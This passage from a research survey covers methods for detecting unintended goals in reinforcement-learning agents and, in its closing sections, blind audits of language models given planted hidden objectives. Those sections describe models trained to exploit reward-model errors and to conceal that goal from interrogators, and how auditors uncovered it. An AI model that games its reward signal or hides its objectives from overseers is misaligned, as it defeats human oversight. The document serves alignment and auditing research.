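Abdel Sadek and colleagues use hand-written generators in their experiments, but they mention world models as another possibility. A world model could produce simulated situations for agents whose real environments are expensive or dangerous to rearrange. But each assumption becomes harder to meet if the world model learned from the same confounded data as the agent.

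The world model first has to generate situations that separate the candidate goals. Suppose every diamond in a set of Minecraft recordings is deep underground. A world model trained on these recordings might still generate a diamond on a beach correctly, if it has learned about diamonds and beaches separately. But it might also turn the diamond into sand a few frames later, because the recordings never show the two together. Random changes to the model's latent state might separate features that nobody has named, but they might also produce situations that could never occur.

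The reward is a bigger problem. In an agent such as Dreamer 4, a learned model supplies the reward for imagined events, and it may have learned the same proxy goal as the policy. Suppose a reward model for CoinRun gives a points for reaching the coin and b points for reaching the right-hand end. In the training data the two always occur together and earn 10 points, so any values with a + b = 10 fit. Now suppose the agent heads for the end in a new level, where it could also collect the coin on the way:

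| Learned reward | Predicted score for going straight to the end | Best predicted score | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, b = 0 (correct) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| a = 5, b = 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| a = 0, b = 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With the last reward model, the search finds no problem. With the middle one, it finds the level, but further training would teach the agent to pursue both the coin and the end of the level. A person could supply the correct reward for the levels the search finds, but this doesn't help with levels it misses because the reward model is faulty.

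Errors in the world model also distort estimates of regret. A diamond that exists only in the world model, as in the earlier example, makes the best predicted score too high, so every sensible policy appears to have high regret. An adversary that searches for high regret will therefore tend to collect these errors. If one in 1,000 imagined situations reveals a proxy goal and ten in 1,000 contain an error with the same apparent regret, only one in 11 of the situations the search returns would be a real failure. Developers could check for these errors by rebuilding the situations in the real environment, which is easy in Minecraft but often impossible in a hospital.

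### Training predictors to disagree

Researchers can start another approach without knowing the correct reward in new situations. They train several predictors to fit the same data but make different predictions on other data. Each predictor then represents a different explanation of what training rewarded, and the situations where their predictions differ may distinguish between these explanations.

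*CoinRun*, a 2023 paper, calls these diversification approaches. Diversification trains several models in order to choose one, rather than combining their outputs as an ordinary ensemble does. The paper tries to solve the CoinRun problem by extending the concepts an agent learned in training to new environments. Its version of the problem has labelled levels, where the coin is at the end and the agent gets a reward for reaching it, and unlabelled levels, where the coin is somewhere else and there is no reward to learn from.

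DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", is a method of this kind. It trains a network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction:

1. Every head learns to give the right answers on the labelled data.
2. On the unlabelled data, training reduces the mutual information between the heads, a measure of how much one head's answers reveal about another's.
3. A person labels a few of the unlabelled examples, and the researchers keep the head that agrees best with these labels.

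Suppose we use this to predict reward in CoinRun. The unlabelled images show the coin alone, the end alone, both, or neither, in equal numbers. If both heads respond to the coin, their answers are always the same and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one responds to the coin and the other to the end, their answers are independent and the mutual information is zero. Training therefore favours heads that respond to different features, even though nobody has specified those features. A researcher could look at an image where the heads give different answers, see a coin in the middle of the level, and work out the two candidate goals.

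This approach still needs unlabelled situations in which the features no longer coincide. It can also produce unhelpful disagreements, because two heads might differ over a background detail that is irrelevant to the agent's goal. A handful of heads will also miss most of the goals that fit the training, since even the original file example had 64. The heads show only which goals are compatible with the reward data, so researchers still have to find out which one the agent pursues.

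Diversification could help with the faulty reward model described above. A developer could train several reward models on the same world model's latent states, search imagined rollouts for situations where their predicted rewards differ, and ask a person what the reward should be. This would direct human attention to uncertain cases, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that all the reward models share.

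### Asking a language model for failure scenarios

Researchers have also asked language models where an agent's training might go wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this with a mouse that learned to find cheese near the upper-right corner of a maze. They paused training after 50 million of 75 million steps and collected 300 of the mouse's runs. They gave GPT-4 Turbo some of them as text and asked in which other settings the mouse might fail to reach the cheese.

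In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent couldn't tell the cheese from its location. One answer listed eight possible problems, including a new cheese location, larger mazes, moving walls, different starting points and objects that resemble cheese. The researchers followed up only on the cheese's location, which they already knew was the problem. Anyone who didn't know that would have had to investigate all eight, which is still a small number. The answer may also have been in GPT-4's training data, because Langosco and colleagues had described the same confound in 2022.

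Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that developers couldn't get rewards in the new mazes or add the mazes to training, so they had GPT-4 compare pairs of the agent's routes through mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4's choices depended partly on which route came first, so they presented each pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

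They repeated this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. For seven sizes, the method improved performance when the cheese was in new places, and for the other three it made no difference. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the same place in training, where reaching the cheese and reaching the corner are the same behaviour. A better reward model can't separate two goals if the agent practises only in mazes where both lead to the same behaviour.

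GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, where guessing would give about 50%, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory took this as a promising sign that a language model can supervise an agent at a task the model can't do itself. But an error rate of 23% is high for a source of reward, and we can infer little from these figures about today's much stronger models.

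Ye and colleagues have since had Claude Opus 4.8 guess the side effects of training data, a task similar to suggesting scenarios, and automated auditors now investigate other language models directly. A maze has few parts, so a short list of scenarios can cover most of what might vary in it. The list is likely to be less complete for an agent that works with thousands of kinds of file or object. It still takes little effort to obtain, and developers could use it to decide what a level generator should be able to change.

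### Detecting unfamiliar situations

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a new situation differs from the training data. Developers might hope to use one to warn them when a proxy goal is about to matter. Detectors can work well on standard reinforcement learning tests. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses only an average over each episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of training. It matched or beat more elaborate detectors with about 600 times less computation.

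Goal misgeneralization seems to be harder to detect. Trinh and colleagues had a standard CoinRun agent ask for help whenever an alarm went off. The help came from a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, which chose the next move. They tried two kinds of alarm:

- Five alarms measured how uncertain the agent was about its next move.
- Two used Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what ordinary training data look like and gives unusual data a high score. One examined the image on the screen and the other examined the agent's internal representation of it.

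All of these alarms did better than never asking for help. But an agent that asked for help equally often at random moments did much better than the five alarms based on uncertainty, and about as well as the better Deep-SVDD alarm. The uncertainty alarms usually went off when the agent reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

To see whether a better alarm was possible, the researchers trained two helpers on the test levels themselves. The helper given the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't, so the image contained the necessary information. The helper given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was in these levels. This is part of the evidence that the agent doesn't represent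 the coin.

In later work on CoinRun and a maze, members of the same group found that a simple rule worked better than sophisticated detectors. Under the rule, the agent asks for help after spending a while on a level without solving it. The rule doesn't check whether the situation is unusual.

An alarm at the right-hand wall comes too late for an agent already in use, but it is still useful in testing before deployment, where failures do little harm. A researcher who sees the agent become uncertain at the wall may guess that it expected the level to end, and can look back to see what it passed on the way. The simple rule would also miss an agent that goes straight to the dish in Cheese on a Dish, because reaching the dish ends the episode before the agent has spent long enough on the level to trigger the rule.

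How unfamiliar a situation looks is also a poor guide to which goals conflict in it. A new background may look very unusual without changing the best action under either goal, while a coin a few pixels across may make the best action under one goal completely different from the best action under the other.

### From a failure to a candidate goal

A search for failures finds situations where an agent does badly, but a researcher still has to work out why. High regret doesn't show that the agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may be unable to do the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that their agents were pursuing the proxy goals by scoring them on those goals in the distinguishing levels. They could do this because they had designed the environments with the proxies in mind. Someone who didn't know the proxy would first have to form a hypothesis about what it was.

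*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a summary of a discussion between two researchers, asks which goal an agent has adopted when several fit its behaviour, and whether training is inherently biased towards simple goals. The first question also arises after a failure, because several goals usually fit the failure too. Suppose an agent in Keys and Chests faces a maze with ten keys and three chests, and collects seven keys before opening a chest. The table gives four hypothetical explanations and what each predicts in three further levels.

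| Explanation | Keys within reach, all chests behind walls | One chest left and close by, a key in hand, other keys far away | On-screen inventory edited to look full |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values keys for their own sake | Collects keys | Collects the keys first | Collects keys |
| It wants to open chests but believes keys are scarce, as they were in training | Ignores the keys | Opens the chest | Goes to the chests |
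| It goes to the nearest object it can use | Collects keys | Opens the chest | Goes to whatever is nearest |
| It wants to fill the on-screen inventory | Collects keys | Collects the keys first | Ignores the keys |

The original failure fits all four agents equally well. The agents also need different remedies, since the second already has the intended goal and needs only to correct its belief. Training on more mazes with plentiful keys might improve all four agents' behaviour in such mazes, but developers wouldn't know what they had changed. An agent that wanted to fill the inventory, for example, might keep a milder form of that goal and act on it in another setting.

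A collection of failures narrows the possible explanations more than a single failure does. For example, a researcher can move the cheese to each open square in a maze and record where the agent fails. An agent that always goes to the corner should fail unless the cheese is there or on its route. An agent that seeks cheese but searches only near the corner should succeed throughout that area. An adversary's store of levels is less suitable for this comparison because it contains mainly failures, so the researcher also needs similar levels in which the agent succeeds.

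Some policies are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree to choose an agent's actions. A decision tree makes a series of simple checks on its input, such as whether a particular square contains lava. In the case study, the target was always in the top-right corner during training and the lava never moved. The agent solved this task consistently, and the researchers could look for signs of misgeneralization in the tree itself, without designing complex test cases. If none of the checks leading to an action involves the target, the agent can't be responding to the target's position. Most agents use neural networks, which researchers can't read this way without further tools.

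## Finding candidates in the internal features of world-model agents

Researchers can't ask a world-model agent such as DreamerV3 what it is trying to do, but they can examine the numbers it computes before each action. Some of these numbers may track things the agent pursues, including things nobody suspected.

If the policy is a decision tree, reading it may be enough to find a candidate goal. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a case where SYMPOL learned to reach a target that never moved. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent hadn't learned the actual task. When they moved the target or the lava, the agent got stuck. They then retrained it with both in random positions.

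The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck may just have lost the ability to do the task. The tree showed that the agent relied on where things had been in training. That is a good reason to list "reach the top-right corner" as a candidate goal, but it doesn't show that the agent was trying to reach the corner.

A developer could fit a decision tree to a trained neural network's choices. The SYMPOL paper warns that such conversions lose information, so the developer can't be sure that the tree describes the original policy. A tree that copies 99% of the network's choices might miss the rare ones that would reveal a proxy goal.

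### From latent states to candidate goals

Researchers could use the agent's reward predictor, critic and actor to draw up a list of candidates:

1. They run the agent many times and record its latent state at every step.
2. They decompose the latent states into features, without using any labels.
3. They remove one feature at a time and measure how much the predicted reward, the estimated value and the action probabilities change.
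4. They take the features with the largest effects and look at the situations in which each one is most active.
5. They write each of these features as a candidate goal, and add a situation in which it would lead to a different choice from the intended goal.

The second step is necessary because a single number in a latent state rarely has a clear meaning. Networks often represent more features than they have numbers to store them in, so each number takes part in representing several features. This is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo it by rewriting each latent state h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

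f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c))

ĥ = W_dec f + b

The first line, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature, sets negative activations to zero (the ReLU function) and keeps only the K largest. The second line, the decoder, adds up the active features to produce ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and c to minimize the squared difference between h and ĥ. Another common version replaces the fixed K with a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations.

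*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies robot policies using a dictionary of 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at once. The dictionary was trained on 500 runs.

Researchers often use a simpler tool called a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity, such as a ball's position, from a network's activations. Someone has to choose that quantity before training the probe. Sparse autoencoders don't require this, and *Position* (2025) recommends them for discovering unknowns. The features they find still need testing, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features it finds in image models as a source of hypotheses for controlled experiments.

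The results also depend on which part of the latent state researchers record. DreamerV3 keeps a running memory and computes a probability distribution, from which it draws a random sample at each step. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tried to read a task variable from each part. Only the full distribution allowed this across the saved versions of the model tested, while the sample, the distribution's most likely value and the memory did not.

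For the third step, if d_j is the direction of feature j and f_j its activation, the feature's effect on the estimated value V is

V(h) − V(h − f_j d_j)

The effect on predicted reward is calculated the same way, and KL divergence can measure the change in action probabilities. Researchers should keep the three rankings separate because the critic and the actor can differ. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the critic assigned high value to the end wall, while the actor kept moving right.

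Here is an invented example. A robot in a simulated warehouse has to take each box to the bay whose number is on the label. In training, a truck was always waiting at that bay and drove off once the box was aboard, but the developers haven't noticed this. They record 10,000 latent states and get these results for four features:

| Feature | Most active when | Share of states where active | Value lost when removed, where active | Average value lost over all states |
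|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The robot is holding a box | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 340 | A box is next to a truck | 5% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 77 | The floor ahead is clear | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 901 | A truck is driving off | 0.2% | 4.0 | 0.008 |

Feature 901 ranks last by average effect but first by its effect where it is active. Averaging hides the effects of rarely active features, just as it hides regret in rare levels, so the developers should look at both rankings.

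Suppose that removing features 12 and 77 doesn't change the predicted reward. Holding a box and having a clear floor are then probably just steps towards something else. The other two features suggest the candidates "take boxes to whichever bay has a truck" and "make trucks drive off". The developers could test the first by parking a truck at the wrong bay. The second is less certain, because the critic may predict reward when a truck departs only because that indicates a successful delivery. Still, both candidates involve trucks, which the developers had not considered before they looked at the features.

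### The maze agent's cheese channels

The best-known search for a goal inside a trained agent used a simpler method. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the mouse agents from Langosco and colleagues, a network with 3.5 million parameters and no separate world model. The agent had been trained in mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

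About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that works roughly like a map of the maze. The researchers plotted these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places. In 11 of the channels, the strongest activations moved with the cheese.

To check whether the agent used these channels, the researchers ran it in one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. They then checked its most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. That move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, by representing where the cheese is.

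The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. They measured this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. It was higher still when they moved the real cheese to the square, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

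They also calculated how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

Mini and colleagues chose this network because they knew it misgeneralized, and they already suspected both the cheese and the corner as goals. Their experiments are good evidence that researchers can find and edit a representation of a goal in a trained network, but much weaker evidence that someone who didn't suspect the cheese would have picked out those 11 channels. The channels also track the intended goal, whereas a developer would most need to find the unintended one. To make the corner vector, the researchers compared each maze with a version whose top-right point was higher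 up, so they had to think of the corner first.

A more specific candidate came from the agent's behaviour. The researchers tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese in each of about 5,000 mazes. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time, and using three measures of distance raised this to 82.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for walking distance. This suggests the candidate "go to the cheese if it looks close, and otherwise to the corner", which a list containing only "cheese" and "corner" would omit.

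### World models and robot policies

Little work of this kind has been done on agents with learned world models, and most of it isn't about goals. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could recover the ball's horizontal position in Breakout fairly well, with R² scores of 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, where 1 is perfect, and the paddle's position almost perfectly.

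Zhang then shifted IRIS's internal activations in the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions, but the evidence is weak, because larger shifts in many other directions would probably do the same, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. But the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball directions, so the model may rely more on the paddle.

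Another of Zhang's experiments is closer to an unlabelled search. IRIS divides the screen into 16 patches, and Zhang replaced each one to see which mattered most to the predictions. In Breakout, the patch containing the score and some of the bricks mattered most. If an agent's estimated value depended on the same patch, a researcher might add "make the displayed score go up" to the list of candidate goals. But Zhang measured only the effect on predictions about the game and did not test any agent's goal.

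Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, studied a complete agent. Parts of the network with as little as 0.16% of its parameters were enough to keep full performance on the tasks. Edits based on these parts changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. These results are encouraging for attempts to trace a behaviour to a small part of a network, but Sobotka was looking for the agent's memory of a task, not an unintended goal.

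WorldModelLens, software presented in *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), may make such studies easier. It applies probes, sparse autoencoders and edits to several kinds of world model, and can replay a recorded run with an edited activation to show how the model's predicted future changes. The paper demonstrates it on I-JEPA, an image model that doesn't predict reward, estimate value or choose actions, so the third step of the procedure would have nothing to measure. Tests on full-scale Dreamer agents were still in progress.

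Researchers have used sparse autoencoders more on robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements than on world-model agents. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* looks for features associated with successful and failed runs. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they are more strongly associated with success or a particular kind of failure.

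Starting from failures, like searching for high regret, doesn't require anyone to name a goal first. But an agent with a proxy goal may succeed in every recorded run, leaving no failures to compare. Associations between features and failures also don't show that a feature causes anything. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests for causal effects by steering, or holding a feature at a high value while the policy runs.

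None of these studies started from unlabelled features in a world-model agent and found a goal that nobody had suspected, so the five-step procedure is still a proposal.

### Information the agent has but doesn't use

A network can contain information that has little influence on how well it acts. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several versions of a world model on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The R² scores of linear probes that predicted the task state and the agent's action varied by no more than about 0.03 across four of the versions, but the success rates of those versions ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

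A list based on what probes can decode would therefore include many things that the agent doesn't pursue. Ranking features by the effect of removing them is better. But the direct effect covers only the current step, so a researcher may want to use the world model to simulate what happens next.

Vakalis shows why this can mislead. Vakalis tested three separately trained copies of LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from video without any reward, on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot's speed could be read from the latent state in all three. Vakalis then changed the commands to the robot's joints and compared the real effect on its speed after five steps with the effect the models predicted. Their predictions were less accurate than predicting no effect. Each predicted latent state as a whole changed in nearly the right direction, but the part of the change that represented speed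 was almost unrelated to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

Five copies of another model, PreJEPA, didn't fail this badly, though their imagined effects were still less accurate than the same measurement made on the real outcome. Accurate reward prediction doesn't guarantee that a model predicts the effects of actions well either. Among five sizes of TD-MPC2, performance fell as errors about the effects of actions grew, while the error in predicted reward stayed small. Vakalis compared these closely related models on only one task, so the pattern may not be general, but it is still a reason to check an edited feature's effects in the real environment when possible.

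### Whether people notice what they don't suspect

The fourth step of the procedure relies on a person noticing what a set of situations have in common. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a similar ability with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

They deliberately confounded the training data for estimating age from hand X-rays, detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. For example, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray from a child who hadn't reached puberty. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They classed a model as relying on a cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time. In their "normal" models, this happened less than 10% of the time.

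They then tried three kinds of explanation:

- Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the prediction. They usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they often did so for normal models too. They were unreliable for the blurred background.
- Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined. They revealed the tag and the stripes, but only if someone had included these as concepts. The scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models.
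- Rankings of training images show which ones influenced a prediction most. They were useful only to someone who knew the cue and could choose a suitable image to examine.

The heat-map results are less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods produced different maps for the faulty and normal models, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which are weak by the paper's rule of thumb. But an engineer who has only the faulty model has no maps from a normal model to compare with.

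Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
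|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people who hadn't been warned somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had been warned and could see concept scores rejected it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation in this setting. A good score would mean the explanations contain the necessary information, but users would still have to recognise it.

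Neither result settles how well sparse autoencoders would do. Sparse autoencoders avoid the main weakness of concept scores, since nobody has to define the concepts. But if a feature responds to blurred backgrounds and its top examples all happen to be photographs of dogs, a researcher might label it "dogs". The researcher could reduce this risk by also looking at similar photographs that don't activate the feature.

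### Features without names

Some features may have no simple description, because an agent may divide the world into different variables than its developers do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* set this possibility aside, but a search through an agent's features is likely to encounter such differences.

Features that are active much of the time are hard to interpret, because their top examples may have nothing obvious in common. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines language-model features that are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens. Researchers had been unsure whether these were artifacts of the method. The paper argues that they are real and finds that some of them track position in the text. A researcher who discarded every such feature in a game-playing agent as noise might discard the ones that track the agent's position in the level,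 which could be the basis of a proxy goal.

A researcher can still test a candidate such as "seek whatever activates feature 411" by finding pairs of situations that differ mainly in this feature and seeing which the agent prefers. However, they couldn't tell from a description of a hospital or a warehouse whether the feature would become active there. They would have to run the agent in a realistic trial and record when it does.

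### Confounds in the dictionary

Searching without labels doesn't remove the problem of confounded features. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the recorded runs, so if two features always occur together in those runs, it may learn a single feature for both.

Suppose that in CoinRun, seeing the coin changes the latent state by 1 unit in one direction, and seeing the end wall changes it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. Each feature in the dictionary has a direction of length 1, as in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to robot policies. When the agent sees both objects, the activations of separate coin and wall features add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can describe the same state with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the combined feature. So does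 a limit on the number of active features, because the combined feature counts as one feature instead of two.

The top examples of this feature would all show a coin next to a wall. A researcher might label the feature "reach the coin" and conclude that the agent had learned the intended goal. The researcher can tell whether the feature responds to the coin or the wall only if the recordings include levels where the coin is somewhere else. An adversary that searches for levels with high regret could supply some, but only if its generator can move the coin.

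The dictionary can also leave out a feature altogether. Suppose that a latent state contains a component of size a in some feature's direction, and that this direction is at right angles to those of the other active features. With the penalty λ, the best activation f for this feature minimises

(a − f)² + λf

The answer is f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. If λ is 0.4, a well-trained autoencoder drops any component smaller than 0.2, even if the actor is very sensitive to it. Researchers can check for this by giving the agent the approximation ĥ in place of h. If its choices change, the dictionary is missing something that affects them. If they don't change, the dictionary was sufficient for those runs, but perhaps not for others.

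A larger dictionary may split a feature into several narrower ones. In the warehouse example, it might replace "a box is next to a truck" with eight features, one for each bay. If they shared the effect equally, each would have an average effect of 0.10 / 8 = 0.0125, and all eight would rank below the clear floor. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which examines driving models, describes nested dictionaries that could help. The first few features have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so does each larger set. The smaller sets tend to capture general features, and the larger sets add more specific ones. A researcher could find "truck" in a small set before looking at individual bays.

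A dictionary can't include a feature that never appears in the recordings. Over millions of training steps, an agent may have learned to respond to a situation that doesn't occur in a few hundred recorded runs. For example, 500 runs have about a 61% chance of missing a situation that occurs in one run in 1,000. The developers can reduce this risk by recording runs from throughout training, if they have kept the data.

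Finally, an agent may pursue some goals without relying on a feature. An agent that always moves right doesn't need to detect anything to choose its direction. Removing one feature at a time might change when it jumps, but it would still run to the right. The procedure is best at finding goals that depend on something that varies, such as the position of a truck, and may miss a fixed habit that anyone watching the agent play would notice.

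### Recovering a world model from a policy

We can sometimes learn what an agent knows about its environment without looking inside the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can carry out a wide range of instructions. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, we can infer from its choice which option is more likely to succeed. Their algorithm gives an agent many such either-or goals and uses its choices to estimate the probability that an action in one state leads to another state.

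The error in this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true probability. For an agent that can pursue only immediate outcomes, the method may reveal nothing.

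The algorithm assumes that the agent is pursuing the goals it receives, so it isn't a way to find an unknown goal. Richens and colleagues contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. If the maintenance robot had come to prefer visiting the engineer, it might do so even when the repair was easy. It would then no longer meet the theorem's condition on success rates, and the algorithm could wrongly infer from those visits that repairs usually fail.

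## Auditing language models without knowing the goal

Investigators can question a language agent and read its answers. Several research groups have tested whether this is enough for investigators to find a goal they haven't been told about. In these tests, called blind audits, the researchers plant a secret behaviour in a model, then score the investigators on whether they name it.

The two main tests are a game that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran with four teams of researchers in 2025, and AuditBench, a set of 56 models that an automated investigator examined in 2026.

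### The auditing game of 2025

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted goal. The goal was to get high scores from the reward models used in training. The researchers planted it in four steps:

1. They made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.
2. They trained the model on documents that presented these errors as real.
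3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held out the other five.
4. They trained it never to admit the reason for its behaviour.

The researchers then had to check that they had planted a goal and not just 47 habits, so they tested the model on the five held-out errors and on new errors introduced only during the test. The table shows why both tests were useful.

| What the model might have learned | 47 trained errors | Five held-out errors | New errors |
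|---|---|---|---|
| 47 separate habits | Exploits them | Ignores them | Ignores them |
| To do everything the documents say reward models like | Exploits them | Exploits them | Ignores them |
| To get high scores from reward models | Exploits them | Exploits them | Exploits them |

The model tended to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, including things it hadn't been trained to do. This supports the last row, though a model playing the part of an assistant that exploits reward models would behave the same way.

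The researchers gave the model to four teams who didn't know how it had been trained. Three teams also received a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth received none. After a period of open investigation, the researchers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain the behaviour's root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

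The teams began by chatting with the model and noting its many odd answers. They also asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, in which an investigator writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. When the teams started an answer with a fake private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

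The most successful team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into features. One of its researchers found the crucial training data in 90 minutes:

1. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active.
2. One of these features was most active on training documents about errors in reward models.
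3. These documents described all the errors. A team that had found them could get the full list by reading them, or by asking the model what it knew about the subject.
4. The team could then explain the odd behaviour it had been told about. The model put chocolate in unsuitable recipes, for example, because it had learned that reward models like chocolate.

Three of the four teams named the goal and identified the 52 errors, but the team without training data failed. Anthropic calls access to the data crucial, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams. It also notes that a real model's training data may not include a small set of documents that fully explains what is wrong. The CoinRun agent's training levels, for example, contained nothing that described its goal of moving right.

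The winning team may not have needed to look inside the model to find the documents. The researchers later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the sentence about concerning behaviours, and this found the documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

### Testing techniques with a known answer

The researchers also studied eight auditing techniques separately from the game, when they already knew the goal. One test started with an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text found only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, while others were about cooking. By turning the reward-model features on and off, the researchers showed that these features caused the model to add chocolate.

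This diagnosis comes from intervening on the network's internal state, and it is better evidence than the search for documents. But it doesn't show that a blind auditor would have picked the right features from the list, since the researchers knew which ones would be suspicious.

Another technique, user persona sampling, had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model had learned to hide its goal when writing as the assistant but not when writing as the user, and it sometimes wrote revealing questions. In third-person sampling, the model instead continues a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely.

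User persona sampling revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% for third-person sampling. Even the lower rate could be useful, because an auditor who took 250 samples would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. The auditor would still have to recognise which answers were revealing.

### The Llama replication

Neither technique worked when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, they trained the model on the original documents, then on pairs of answers so that it would prefer the one that exploited more errors. The model also learned to exploit errors they had held out. Finally, they used an automated interrogator to find questions that made the model confess, and trained it to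 prefer answers that concealed the goal.

After this, the interrogator almost never got a confession, even when it knew the secret or could prefill the model's answers. User persona sampling and third-person sampling also revealed almost nothing. The model still exploited the errors as often as before, so an auditor could see the odd behaviour but couldn't get the model to explain it.

The researchers then looked at the 20 sparse autoencoder features with the highest total activation at the point where the model starts its answer. One of them was active both on the documents about reward models and when the model exploited an error, for example by giving a country's population in brackets, using unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. This suggests that a shared mechanism was behind these different habits.

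In the original Llama model, however, the same feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who labelled it from those examples would probably have ignored it. The researchers didn't run a blind audit, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal.

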